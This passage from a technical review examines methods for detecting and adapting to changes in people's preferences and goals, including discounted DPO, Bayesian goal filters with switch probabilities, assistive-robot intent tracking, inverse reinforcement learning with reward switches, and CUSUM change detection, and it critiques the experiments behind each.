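$$\gamma = 1 - \left(\frac{B}{dT}\right)^{1/2}$$

where d is the number of parameters that describe a preference. More movement per step calls for faster forgetting. More parameters call for slower forgetting, because they take more data to estimate. For the running example, with d = 1, T = 1,000 and B = 1.25, the formula gives γ ≈ 0.965. That is a good choice for a shift 50 comparisons ago, with an error of about 0.08, but this is partly luck. The formula contains no date, so it would give the same γ for a shift five comparisons ago, when the average estimate would be 0.65.

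The formula also requires B in advance, but knowing how far preferences had moved would already solve much of the problem. B has no natural default either, because it depends on the scale of the parameters.

With this γ, Son and colleagues derive a bound on regret, which here means the expected reward lost at time T compared with a model trained for the true preferences at T. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the bound for n comparisons is

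$$d \, B^{1/2} \, n^{-1/4}$$

Halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. Standard methods for fixed preferences need only four times as much, because their rate is n^(−1/2). The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the comparisons cover those features adequately, and that each time step has a similar amount of data.

The bound cannot hold for every pattern of drift that the budget allows. If preferences stay fixed until the step just before T and then reverse, using the whole budget at once, every comparison in the data reflects the old preferences and no method could learn the new ones. Yet the bound still shrinks toward zero as n grows. The error appears to be in the treatment of tracking error, where the proof replaces a sum over dates with something close to an average. That is reasonable if the drift is spread fairly evenly over the period, but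 it fails if the drift is concentrated near the end, because the date of the shift matters as much as its size, as in the running example.

### Experiments with simulated drift

Son and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of data, creating the drift themselves each time.

| Data | How preferences changed over 100 steps | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic choices | Eight parameters rotated to new values during the middle third | Accuracy above 80% for γ from 0.5 to 0.97 |
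| GlobalOpinionQA | Answers moved from US opinion to that of Germany, Japan or Brazil | Above 60%, against about 55% for methods that ignore dates |
| UltraFeedback | Labels switched from one reward model to another | Up to 20 points better than methods that ignore dates |
| Helpful–harmless | Labels switched from a helpfulness score to a safety score | Over 10 points better than DPO when the change was gradual |

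The synthetic experiment had 20 comparisons per step, and the researchers averaged the results over ten runs. Ordinary DPO did worst. A sliding window of 33 steps eventually did about as well as discounting but needed more training. Longer windows included conflicting answers and did worse. Above γ = 0.97, the discounted method began to behave like ordinary DPO. The parameters travel a distance of about 3.14, so the theoretical formula gives γ ≈ 0.94, well within the range that worked.

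That wide range is partly due to the design. Preferences had been stable for the 34 steps before the test, so any fairly short memory held mostly answers that reflected current preferences. Even γ = 0.5, with an effective sample size of three steps, left about 60 comparisons for estimating eight parameters. A shift shortly before the test would have made the choice of γ matter more.

For the other three datasets, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat, a language model with seven billion parameters. GlobalOpinionQA contains survey questions and the distribution of answers in each country. The first 33 steps used American answers, the last 33 used answers from a second country, and the steps between mixed the two. The researchers kept only responses whose probabilities differed between the two countries by at least 0.2, which made the drift larger than it would be across the whole survey.

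The UltraFeedback experiment used 10,000 training comparisons. It placed the switch between two reward models at step 51, 66 or 81, and varied the share of comparisons on which they disagreed from 50% to 100%. With γ = 0.95, the discounted method stayed above 50% accuracy throughout. Its advantage was largest when the switch came late and most labels conflicted.

The weights explain this pattern. With a switch at step 81, labels from before the switch make up 80% of the data, but γ = 0.95 reduces their share of the weight to about 35%, so the new labels outweigh them. If the switch came fewer than about 13 steps before the end, the old labels would have most of the weight, and the same γ would favor outdated preferences. The experiments did not include a switch that late.

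For abrupt changes in the helpful–harmless data, the researchers calculated γ from the change point itself:

$$\gamma = 1 - \frac{\ln 100}{100 - t_{\text{change}}}$$

For a change at step 80, this gives γ ≈ 0.77, so a comparison from that step gets about 0.5% of the newest comparison's weight. The formula effectively uses the date of the shift to limit how far back the method looks. The results therefore show what discounting can do when someone already knows that date, which a system in use would not. The printed formula for the gradual version also seems to swap the weights of the old and new rewards in the middle third, presumably by mistake.

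Son and colleagues conclude that discounting does no harm when preferences are stable, because it matched ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback data without a shift. That result may depend on having many clean labels. With about 100 comparisons per step, γ = 0.95 leaves an effective sample of roughly 3,900. A reward model gives the same label each time it scores the same pair, whereas people in the small chatbot study in the previous section reversed about a third of their choices within three days. With noisier or fewer labels, losing data would hurt performance more. The test set of 500 comparisons has a margin of error of about four points, so it could also miss a small drop in performance.

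The simulated shifts were also severe. The discounted method and ordinary DPO performed about equally well when 70% or fewer of the comparisons had conflicting labels. If a real population changes its mind on one question in ten, these experiments give little reason to expect that discounting all older feedback would help.

### Why adding the date to the prompt did not help

Son and colleagues also tried appending the time step to each prompt and training with ordinary DPO, hoping that the model would learn how preferences changed over time. On the GlobalOpinionQA data, this did not meaningfully improve on DPO without time steps.

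One likely reason is that the test came at step 101, a number that never appeared in training. The model had to infer that 101 should be treated like 99 and 100 because it comes late in the sequence. The date also affects the DPO loss only if it changes the relative probability of the two responses. A model that learns to treat all prompts from step 90 differently, but treats both responses alike, does not reduce its loss. To benefit, it must learn which kinds of response have become more popular and apply that to prompts it has not seen. The unweighted loss also keeps rewarding it for fitting old comparisons.

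The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Replacing the step numbers with "before" and "after" would help, since "after" would appear in both training and testing. If accuracy then rose, the unfamiliar date was probably the problem.

Putting recent feedback in the prompt worked no better in a study of product reviews. *PREFER* (Roy, Capponi and Goyal, 2026) describes a system that selects review sentences for a shopper, summarizes them and learns from a feedback score between 0 and 1. In one comparison, a language model saw the recently selected sentences and their scores, then chose the next ones. Its average feedback near the end was 0.474, against 0.468 for the same model without recent feedback. The paper's own system, which keeps an explicit estimate of the shopper's preferences, averaged 0.701. The shoppers were simulated, and their feedback came from the same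 set of product aspects that the system used, which gave the system an advantage.

### Adapting without retraining

A model may use recent examples better if it is trained to do so. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, trained a transformer on comparisons from many kinds of people. At test time, the model receives a few comparisons from someone new and predicts that person's next choice without changing its parameters. If the method were applied to one person over time, it would work like a sliding window, because leaving an answer out of the input would remove its influence on later predictions.

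The researchers prove that a simplified transformer cannot do this correctly for every new person from choices alone, even with unlimited examples. Their model averages the examples and applies one fixed linear transformation to the average. In the Bradley–Terry model, however, the average choice is a curved function of the reward gap that flattens as the gap grows. A single linear transformation cannot undo that curve for all possible preferences.

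Sun and colleagues describe this as a basic limit on what choices can reveal, but they prove it only for their simplified model. Repeated choices contain information about the size of a reward gap, since a 70% preference implies a gap of 0.85. Ordinary maximum-likelihood fitting can recover that size, given enough suitable comparisons.

Their solution is to record how long each choice takes. In the drift-diffusion model of decisions, people choose faster when one option is much better, and with suitable units

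$$\text{reward gap} = \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{\text{average choice}}{\text{average response time}}$$

where a choice counts as +1 or −1. This ratio is proportional to the reward gap, so a linear transformation is enough. In simulations with GPT-2, response times made a large difference for preferences unlike those in training.

| Information given to GPT-2 | Familiar preferences | New preferences |
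|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 92.5% | 69.4% |
| Choices and response times | 90.5% | 87.5% |

The researchers also used data from 42 people choosing between pairs of snacks. With 16 examples from people outside the training group, using response times raised accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5%. With only four examples, accuracy rose from 58.1% to 60.5%, so the method needs some feedback after a shift before it can adapt well.

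These tests involved new people, and nobody's preferences changed during them. Over time, one person's response times can also change for reasons unrelated to their preferences. If a tired rater takes twice as long over every question, the formula halves all the estimated reward gaps even though the rater's preferences are the same. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that reliable response times may be hard to collect.

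Another approach is to reduce how much the system has to relearn. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) represent each person's reward model as a weighted combination of shared reward functions. Their experiments used only two, so adapting to a new person meant adjusting two weights. They train the starting weights so that a single update on a few comparisons works well. On PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot conversations, their method predicted 65.3% of choices correctly, compared with 64.4% for the best alternatives.

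Having few personal weights should also help after a shift, since fewer parameters take fewer answers to estimate. But it would help only if the person's new preferences were still a combination of the shared functions. Cai and colleagues did not test this, and their method assumes that preferences stay fixed while it adapts.

### Recent feedback must cover what changed

Reweighting cannot help if the recent data contain no information about the preference that shifted. Roy and colleagues show how this can happen. Their system represents a shopper's interests as weights on ten aspects of a product. After each summary, it raises the weights of the aspects the summary emphasized if the feedback was better than usual, and lowers them if it was worse.

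In one simulation, a shopper's interest moved gradually from one aspect to another. The researchers tried two versions of the system, and the estimates lagged behind in both. The version that chose sentences partly at random gradually shifted its weight to the new aspect. The version that always chose the sentences with the highest estimated value recovered less well, probably because it seldom showed the shopper anything about the new aspect and so got little feedback on it. The researchers present this as a single illustration and report no measured detection delay.

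The update rule also affects the lag. The system takes smaller steps as feedback accumulates, which suits a fixed preference but makes later shifts harder to follow. A minimum weight for every aspect counteracts this by limiting how far old evidence can lower an aspect's weight. The paper's regret bound grows with the total change in the shopper's preferences, much like the variation budget. Roy and colleagues note that the bound does not show how closely the estimates follow those preferences.

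*PEARL* (2026) reports a similar benefit from exploration in a simulation where only 75% of users change. Their rewards gradually reversed over three rounds of training and then stayed fixed. Every method's average reward fell sharply during the drift. *PEARL*'s method then recovered, overtook a greedy alternative in the fourth round and finished 3.6 points ahead in the tenth. The paper attributes the gain to exploration during the drift, which gave the method information it could use once preferences settled.

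A single discount factor also works poorly under partial drift, because it heavily discounts older feedback that is still useful for users whose preferences have not changed. Separate discount factors for each person or topic would avoid this, but there would be less data for choosing each one.

### Keeping old behavior while learning new preferences

A language model can also forget things that its developers want it to keep. Training on new comparisons changes parameters that affect many behaviors, so a model that learns to give shorter answers may also become worse at refusing dangerous requests. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, survey methods of continual alignment, which update a model's preferences repeatedly while trying to preserve earlier training. In simplified form, many of these methods minimize

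$$\text{loss on new preferences} + \lambda \times \text{departure from earlier behavior}$$

where a larger λ preserves more of the past.

COPR builds on DPO and uses targets from earlier stages of training to limit the new update. CPPO adds similar protection to PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF. LifeAlign keeps a memory of earlier preferences, while LEMoE divides the model into specialized parts so an update affects only some of them.

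These methods do the opposite of discounting, since they protect behavior learned from earlier feedback. This is useful if the user still wants that behavior, but if they have changed their mind, it holds the model to an outdated preference, much as old comparisons do in ordinary DPO. Chen and colleagues distinguish the loss of a desirable old behavior from a conflict between old and new norms, and find that most current methods address only the loss. They suggest keeping safety constraints in a fixed part of the model and learning other preferences in a part that can change. Someone would still have to decide which preferences belong in each part, and whether the latest preference should take priority at all.

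Testing any of these methods properly requires data on real people whose preferences change over time. Cai and colleagues observe that existing benchmarks mainly provide snapshots of preferences, and Chen and colleagues call for evaluations that follow models over longer periods. The kidney-patient study by Keswani and colleagues has some of the right features, including dated sessions and repeat questions for the same people. Researchers could fit models with different discount factors to its first four sessions and see which best predicts the fifth. But the sessions were only about two days apart, so this test would provide little evidence about changes over months.

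## Inferring a changed goal from a person's actions

Discounting gives old feedback less weight whether or not the person's preferences have changed. A system that observes a person's actions can instead treat a change of goal as one possible explanation for them. A goal here is a simple reward function that favors reaching a particular place or finishing a particular task, so switching goals is an abrupt, small-scale preference shift.

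The usual tool is a Bayesian filter, which keeps a probability for each candidate goal and revises it after every action. The simplest filters assume the goal never changes. In *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026), for example, a person operates a robot remotely. The system multiplies each goal's current probability by how likely the person's latest movement command and gaze would be if they had that goal. The commuter's odds of 55 to 1 came from the same kind of calculation.

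### Adding a switch probability

To allow for a change, the filter needs one extra step before each update. It assumes that the person changes goal with probability s at every step. Suppose there are two goals, A and B, and p is the current belief that the goal is A. The extra step spreads some of that belief to the other goal:

$$p' = (1-s)\,p + s\,(1-p)$$

The filter then applies Bayes' rule to the new action a:

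$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{P(a \mid A)\,p'}{P(a \mid A)\,p' + P(a \mid B)\,(1-p')}$$

The action probabilities usually come from the softmax choice model. With m goals instead of two, it is common to divide s equally among the other m − 1 goals.

Suppose that 80% of a person's actions fit their true goal, that s = 0.1, and that belief in A starts at 50%. After ten actions toward A, that belief is about 96%. Then the person acts toward B. The spreading step lowers belief in A to 87%, which is odds of 6.8 to 1. An action toward B is four times as likely if the goal is B as if it is A, so it divides the odds by four, leaving 1.7 to 1, or 63%. A second action toward B lowers belief in A to 28%, and a third lowers it to 11%.

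The next table repeats the calculation for other values of s.

| s | Belief in A after ten actions toward A | After one toward B | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 0.01 | 99.7% | 95% | 80% | 49% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 63% | 28% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 88% | 32% | 16% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

At s = 0 the spreading step does nothing, so every action in the history counts equally. Ten actions toward A and three toward B leave a surplus of seven, so the odds still favor A by 4⁷, or 16,384 to 1. The person would have to act toward B eleven times in a row, counting those three, before the filter favored B. At s = 0.5 the spreading step resets the belief to 50% every time, so only the latest action counts. Values above 0.5 would mean the person usually alternates between goals.

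Between these extremes, s limits the probability that the filter can assign to a goal before it processes a new action. With s = 0.1, the probability of A is at most 90% at that point, however long the record. The odds for A are therefore at most 9 to 1, which two contrary actions can overturn.

The spreading step works somewhat like a discount factor, but its strength depends on the current belief. Near 50%, it multiplies the log odds by about 1 − 2s, so s = 0.1 acts like γ = 0.8. At 96%, with the same s, it removes about 42% of the log odds.

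A single mistake has little lasting effect. If the person in the example acts toward B once by accident and then returns to A, belief in A falls to 63% and recovers to 86%, 94% and 96% over the next three actions. Two mistakes in a row would make the filter favor B. When one action in five is a mistake, runs of two or more mistakes start about three times in every 100 actions, so false alarms would occur at least that often. With s = 0.01, a false alarm takes three mistakes in a row, which happens about once in 150 actions, but detecting a real switch also takes three actions instead of two. With s = 0.3, every isolated mistake after a long run toward A causes a false alarm.

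The right value of s depends on how often people change goals. An s of 0.1 implies that a goal lasts ten actions on average, which might suit someone tidying a kitchen but not someone driving home.

### How people interpret a change of direction

People make similar inferences when they watch someone turn around in the street. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compared people's judgments about goals with the predictions of four models. Participants watched a dot, described as an intelligent alien, move through a grid of 17 by 9 squares containing three possible goals. A wall, sometimes with a gap, stood in the way. In the first experiment, each of 99 animations paused partway, and 16 people rated how likely each goal was at that moment. In the second, 16 people saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point.

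| Model | What it assumes | Correlation with judgments, experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing goal | The goal may switch after any action | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Latest action | Only the most recent move matters | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Subgoal | One final goal, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Fixed goal | One goal throughout | 0.82 | 0.57 |

The changing-goal model is a filter that includes a probability that the goal switches, and the latest-action rule is its extreme case. The fixed-goal model does especially badly in the second experiment because its inference is the same for every point on a path, while people's answers varied along the path.

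The latest-action rule gives results close to those of the changing-goal model because the goal was clear from most of the paths. When an alien heads straight for one goal, its last move is as informative about that goal as its whole path. The two models differ in trials where the last few moves fit two goals equally well.

In one of these trials, the alien walked around the wall even though a gap offered a shorter route to B. By the tenth step, its recent moves fit A and B equally, but participants rated A nearly twice as likely because an alien heading for B would have used the gap. The latest-action rule gave the two goals about equal probability. When the alien then turned toward B, participants switched to B at once, while the fixed-goal model still gave A the higher probability. The changing-goal model matched participants' judgments both before and after the turn. These trials and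 others like them account for all the large errors of the latest-action rule.

In the first experiment, the fixed-goal model fitted best with β = 0.5, compared with 2.0 for the changing-goal model, where a higher β means more reliable choices. The fixed-goal model cannot represent a change of goal, so it can account for an alien's turn only as carelessness. This requires a low β, which slows learning from every move, including the informative ones. For a reward learner, an apparent fall in someone's β could therefore be a sign of a changed goal.

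The best switch probability also differed between the experiments, at 0.25 in the first and 0.65 in the second. A value of 1 gives the latest-action rule. Baker and colleagues suggest that judging earlier points on a path may have led people to expect changes. They also told participants in the second experiment that scientists were unsure how the aliens decided where to go. A switch probability that works in one setting may therefore be wrong in another.

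High correlations mean that the model's inferences closely match those of human observers, but they don't show that the inferences are correct. The researchers designed each path with one destination in mind, so when participants concluded that an alien had switched from A to B, the path was actually an odd route to B. The study therefore had no actual changes of mind against which to check the judgments.

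### Detours and failed plans

Some changes of direction are part of a plan. In their third experiment, Baker and colleagues showed 23 people several trips by the same alien, some of which passed through the same out-of-the-way square. Participants expected the alien to pass through that square again from a new starting point. The subgoal model predicted their judgments well, with a correlation of 0.96. The correlation for the changing-goal model was only 0.54, because it treated each detour as an arbitrary change of goal and predicted more such changes. Similarly, if someone stops at a market on the way home every Thursday, a filter without subgoals will infer two goal changes a week, one to the market and one back to home.

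Poor planning can also look like a change of goal. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) model people who plan only a few steps ahead, act, and then plan again. In one of their examples, a character heads for a blue gem, then turns back to collect a key it needs for a second door. Under a filter that assumes full planning, the turn would be hard to explain without a change of goal. The limited-planning model explains it with one fixed goal and an incomplete plan.

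That model follows many combinations of goal and plan at once and drops the unlikely ones to save computation. Normally it would never reconsider a dropped goal, so the algorithm occasionally proposes goals close to the character's current position. This corrects premature conclusions about a goal that never changed. A filter for changing goals needs a similar step, since a person may return to a goal that the filter has dropped.

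### Keeping the past actions that still fit

When someone changes goals, some of what they have already done may still be useful. If they switch from making a salad to making a stew, they can still use the vegetables they chopped. Windows and discount factors sort evidence only by age, so they cannot keep the evidence from chopping vegetables and discard the evidence from making salad dressing. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a cooking robot that sorts past actions by whether they fit a possible current goal.

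The robot has a list of recipes and many possible sequences of steps for each. It tracks up to three subsets of the person's past actions, each consistent with at least one recipe, and adds every new action to all of them. The robot assumes the goal is the same until none of the subsets fits a recipe, and then it infers a switch.

After a switch, the robot rebuilds the subsets. It ranks past actions by how many recipes use them and removes the least common ones first, until the remaining actions and the latest one could all belong to the same recipe. It then chooses its next action both to help with the likely recipes and to leave the person the steps that few recipes share. For example, if the robot fetches the ingredients that most recipes need, the person's next action is more likely to reveal what they are making.

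The tests used 30 recipes. A simulated person could start any of them and switch to any of the other 29, giving 870 pairs. The person took turns with the robot, and the average task took 28.7 steps without mistakes. One type of person never changed goal, another switched once and acted perfectly, and a third switched once and made a mistake 10% of the time.

Ghose and colleagues mainly compared the new method with a filter that Jain and Argall (2019) developed in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics* for robots that people partly control. Their adaptation of the filter to cooking spreads belief between goals and then updates on the latest action, as in the worked example. For both types of people who switched recipes, the new method identified the new recipe sooner, made its last wrong guess earlier and wasted fewer steps than the filter. When the person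 never switched, both methods stopped making mistakes about halfway through the task.

These results favor the whole system over the filter but do not show how much the subsets contributed. The new robot chose actions that would reveal the person's goal, while the filter-based robot only watched and assisted. Ghose and colleagues attribute part of the filter's weakness to its short memory, but that depends on s, and they do not report their value of s. Letting the filter-based robot choose actions in the same way and trying several values of s would have separated these effects.

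### When a mistake looks like a switch

The rule for inferring a switch is all or nothing, so a single mistake can trigger it. Suppose someone making a salad has fetched lettuce and tomatoes, then picks up chocolate by accident. If no recipe combines these, every tracked subset stops fitting and the robot infers a switch. Because every rebuilt subset must include the latest action, the robot keeps the mistaken chocolate and drops the correct lettuce and tomatoes.

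If the person next picks up a cucumber, again no subset fits, and the robot can restore the salad ingredients and drop the chocolate. It has then inferred two switches when there were none. If they instead pick up a spoon, which many recipes use, the spoon fits the chocolate recipes too and the error persists. By contrast, in the worked example with s = 0.1, a single contrary action lowered the belief to 63%, and the same goal remained more likely.

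The method still had advantages in the simulations with mistakes, but none of the four performance measures includes false alarms. If the person takes half of the 28.7 steps and errs on 10% of them, about three-quarters of the tasks would include at least one mistake. Many mistakes would be harmless because some recipe could still explain them. But mistakes would still outnumber real switches, since each task has only one, so the false alarm rate matters.

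The rule can also miss a switch if the first steps of the new recipe fit the old one, because at least one subset still fits. In a demonstration with a physical robot, a person began making a berry smoothie and then switched to a fruit parfait. Both use yogurt, so fetching it did not reveal the switch. The robot detected the switch when the person put the yogurt in a glass instead of the blender, whereas the filter did not identify the parfait until the final step.

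The only participant in that demonstration was one of the researchers, who made no mistakes, switched goals at the same point with both methods, and revealed the new goal with the same action each time. The researchers counted a prediction as correct if the right recipe was among the robot's top three. The demonstration shows that the method can run on a real robot, but provides little evidence of how well it would work with an ordinary cook. The method also requires a complete list of goals, strict turn-taking, and actions that nobody repeats.

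### Tracking intentions in assembly work

Real movement is continuous and does not come divided into a few labeled actions. Huang, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation*, tracked the position of a worker's wrist 30 times a second. The worker lined up four pairs of electrical connectors in any order, and a robot arm pushed each pair together. If a push failed, the worker could reach for the robot and guide it by hand.

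Their filter uses the same two steps as the worked example, with s = 0.01 applied at every reading. At 30 readings a second, the chance of at least one switch within a second is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%, and an intention lasts 3.3 seconds on average. Comparing values of s between studies therefore requires knowing the length of each study's time step.

The filter's lower level represents where the worker is reaching, and its upper level represents whether they are working independently or want to guide the robot. This separation is also useful for detecting preference shifts, because a worker who moves from the first connector to the second has a new immediate goal but still wants all four assembled. A system that treated every new immediate goal as a preference shift would falsely report one each time the worker finished a step.

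The robot registers that the worker is aligning a part only after the estimated probability of this has stayed above 80% for two seconds, so a hand passing over the part does not count. It then treats the alignment as ongoing until the probability falls below 25%, which prevents rapid switching back and forth. A request for guidance needs a probability above 90% for half a second. Each of these rules reduces false alarms but delays detection.

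False alarms still happened often. Ten people used versions of the robot with both levels of tracking in 116 usable trials, and in 54 of those trials the robot wrongly concluded at least once that the person wanted to guide it. Some of these people had briefly wanted to guide it. One person reached for the robot because they thought a push had failed, saw that it had not, and withdrew their hand.

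The full system therefore checks its conclusion before fully acting on it. The robot moves slowly toward the person's hand while continuing to track it. If the hand heads for one of the parts for more than a second, the robot returns to its own work. In trials with at least one wrong conclusion, people used an average of 9.3 joules to move the robot when it had this check and 20.5 joules when it did not. The standard errors were 7.4 and 9.5 joules, so this difference could be due to chance. Participants' average rating of how well the robot understood when they wanted to cooperate still rose from 3.7 to 4.7 out of 5.

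The system can test a conclusion by taking a small, reversible action and observing the result. This works here because a wrong approach takes only a second or two to undo. A system that retrained a language model after every suspected preference shift could not undo its mistakes as easily.

### Goals that are not on the list

All the filters described so far can switch only to goals that a designer has listed. If a person wants something else, the filter divides probability among the wrong goals and may assign a high probability to one of them. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lets the list change during the task. The person steers a robot arm with a joystick, and a large language model generates possible goals from a description of the scene and the goals the person has already completed or rejected.

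The method is a particle filter, which represents belief with a limited set of weighted guesses. Each guess is an action and an object, such as opening the oven. The language model makes many proposals, and the system groups those with the same meaning. To decide when it has enough, it estimates the chance that another proposal would repeat an existing group:

$$1 - \frac{\text{number of goals proposed exactly once}}{\text{total number of proposals}}$$

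The method stops collecting proposals from the language model when the estimate reaches 95%. For example, the estimate is 95% if there are 40 proposals and two goals appear only once. The goals that appeared more than once then become the candidates, with starting weights that reflect how often the language model proposed them.

The robot updates these weights by Bayes' rule, according to how closely the person's joystick movements match those each goal would require. Two safeguards help it detect a changed goal. First, no goal can have a weight above 95%, so contrary evidence never has to overcome odds of more than 19 to 1. Second, if the person's movements point away from what every candidate would require, the robot stops assisting and uses that failure when it asks for new candidates. The two-goal filter cannot conclude that no goal fits, so it would have to assign the same movements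 to A or B.

In a study with 12 people, the method had about the same success rate and completion time as steering the robot directly, but people spent less time operating the joystick. Eleven of the 12 preferred it to direct control and two other systems. The study tested unfamiliar goals more than changed ones. It measured how often the robot inferred the right goal, but not how long the robot took to detect that someone had switched goals.

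### Finding the fewest changes in a record of behavior

A goal only roughly summarizes what someone wants. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates a full reward function from behavior, including how much the person values each situation and action. If that reward can change over time, a different reward at every step could explain almost anything the person does. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) address this problem in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* by looking for the explanation with the fewest reward changes.

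Their algorithm works backward through the record. It finds the longest final stretch of behavior that one fixed reward can explain, places a switch at the start of that stretch, and repeats this on what remains. The researchers prove that no other explanation uses fewer switches, because each stretch reaches back as far as it can. They also show that computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

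The researchers tested the algorithm on a simulated agent that moved around a grid of 25 squares for 50 steps while its reward changed five times. The algorithm needed the agent's action probabilities, which they either supplied exactly or estimated from repeated runs. The last column measures how well the inferred stretches between changes match the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the score expected from random guessing.

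| Runs observed | Switches found, out of 5 | Match with true stretches |
|---|---|---|
| Exact probabilities | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 2,000,000 | 4.1 | 0.88 |
| 800,000 | 3.0 | 0.67 |
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |

The method needs so much data because it estimates the action probabilities separately for each of 1,250 combinations of square and step. With 200,000 runs spread evenly, there are about 8,000 observations of each combination. To avoid mistaking noise for a switch, the algorithm accepts any reward that fits within a margin of error at 99.99% confidence. If the five possible actions are equally likely, that margin is about 14% of each probability, which is enough to hide the smaller reward changes. With eight million runs, it is about 2%. Shehab and colleagues report that the algorithm never found more switches than there were, so its errors with too little data are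 missed switches.

No person will repeat the same 50 steps 200,000 times, with their preferences changing at the same moments each time. The model also assumes that the agent knows how its reward will change and plans for it. This suits someone with a routine, who explores in the morning and goes home at night, better than someone who unexpectedly changes their mind. The algorithm works backward from the end, so it is suited to reviewing a finished record, whereas a filter can respond after each action.

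Minimizing the number of switches is also the wrong criterion for gradual change, which might require a switch at every step. For that case, Shehab and colleagues look for a small number of features whose weights vary over time. In their example, an agent cares about being at home and about reaching water, and the two weights drift at random. Given the exact action probabilities, the method recovered both features. The estimated rewards also predicted the agent's behavior in two altered grids better than a single fixed reward did.

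*Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (Krishnamurthy and Yin, 2021) studies an estimator that can run while the reward is changing. The estimator uses the behavior of other algorithms as they learn to infer the reward they are learning to increase. Its step size is constant, so it keeps responding to new evidence. The analysis covers rewards that jump at a slower, equal, or faster rate than the estimator adapts. When the rates are equal, the estimator's movement remains random even in the mathematical limit, and the pattern of that movement changes whenever the reward jumps.

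## Testing a stream of comparisons for a change

Goal filters work when a designer can list the goals a person might have next. Developers who train a reward model on thousands of comparisons have no such list, but they can still check whether the model fits new answers as well as it fit earlier ones. They may want to detect a shift in preferences soon after it happens, using only the feedback received so far, or to find when past shifts occurred in a complete dataset. The second task is easier in one respect, because the answers before and after every possible change point are already available.

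### The cumulative-sum test

A reward model might agree with raters on 70% of new comparisons, and its developers want to know if that figure drops to 55%. If they record whether the model agreed with the rater, rather than which response the rater chose, every comparison gives the same kind of yes-or-no result, even when the responses are unrelated.

The standard tool is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It keeps a running score of the evidence for a drop. Each comparison changes the score by the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of the result at the new rate divided by its probability at the old rate. An agreement contributes ln(0.55/0.70), or −0.24, and a disagreement contributes ln(0.45/0.30), or +0.41. The score never goes below zero:

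$$S_n = \max(0,\; S_{n-1} + \ell_n)$$

Here ℓₙ is the contribution of the latest comparison. The test raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold b.

| Reward model and rater | Contribution | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | −0.24 | 0 |
| Disagree | +0.41 | 0.41 |
| Disagree | +0.41 | 0.81 |
| Agree | −0.24 | 0.57 |
| Agree | −0.24 | 0.33 |
| Disagree | +0.41 | 0.73 |

The floor at zero stops old evidence from delaying the alarm. Without it, 1,000 comparisons at the old rate would lower the score to about −47, and after a real drop the score would need about 950 more comparisons to return to zero. With the floor, the score equals the strongest evidence for a change starting at any point in the record, as *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) shows by writing the test as a maximum over all possible starting times.

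After a real drop to 55%, the average contribution is

$$0.55 \times (-0.241) + 0.45 \times 0.405 \approx 0.050$$

One nat of evidence multiplies the odds of a change by about 2.7. After the change, each comparison adds an average of 0.050 nats. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily data can distinguish two probability distributions. With a threshold of ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats, the detection delay is roughly 6.9/0.050, or 140 comparisons.

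### What the threshold buys

Before any drop, the score tends to fall, but a run of disagreements can still push it over the threshold, b. False alarms are usually measured by the average run length, the average number of comparisons before an alarm when nothing has changed. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) reports that this length grows in proportion to eᵇ, while the delay grows only in proportion to b. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore means raising the threshold by ln 10, or about 2.3, which adds about 46 comparisons to the delay.

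A threshold of ln 1000 guarantees an average run length of at least 1,000, but in this example the true figure is more than 20,000. Developers who can accept a false alarm every 1,000 comparisons could use a threshold near 3.6 and roughly halve the delay, so simulating the test before choosing a threshold is worthwhile. A team that tests 100 topics separately will see false alarms about 100 times as often as a team with one test.

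No test can react much faster than CUSUM with the same protection against false alarms. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that, when false alarms are rare, the worst-case average delay cannot be much less than the logarithm of the required run length, divided by the evidence per observation. He also showed that CUSUM comes close to this limit. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) describes this as the first optimality result of its kind. Later work proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion. These results assume independent answers and known rates before and after the change.

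Detecting a shift in preferences takes many comparisons because each one carries little evidence. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the same theory to detecting when a language model starts to make things up, using 33 measurements per token. It estimates that each observation carries about 3.5 nats of evidence, which is about 70 times as much as a comparison provides here.

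Rater errors reduce the evidence further. Suppose the model matches raters' true preferences 70% of the time before the change and 55% after, and raters give the wrong answer 20% of the time, as the small repeat study of chatbot responses suggested. The observed rates are then 62% and 53%. The drop shrinks from 15 points to 9, the evidence falls to 0.017 nats, and the delay rises to about 410 comparisons.

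| True agreement falls from 70% to | Delay without label errors | Delay with 20% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1,200 | 3,700 |
| 60% | 310 | 920 |
| 55% | 140 | 410 |
| 50% | 79 | 230 |
| 30% | 20 | 59 |

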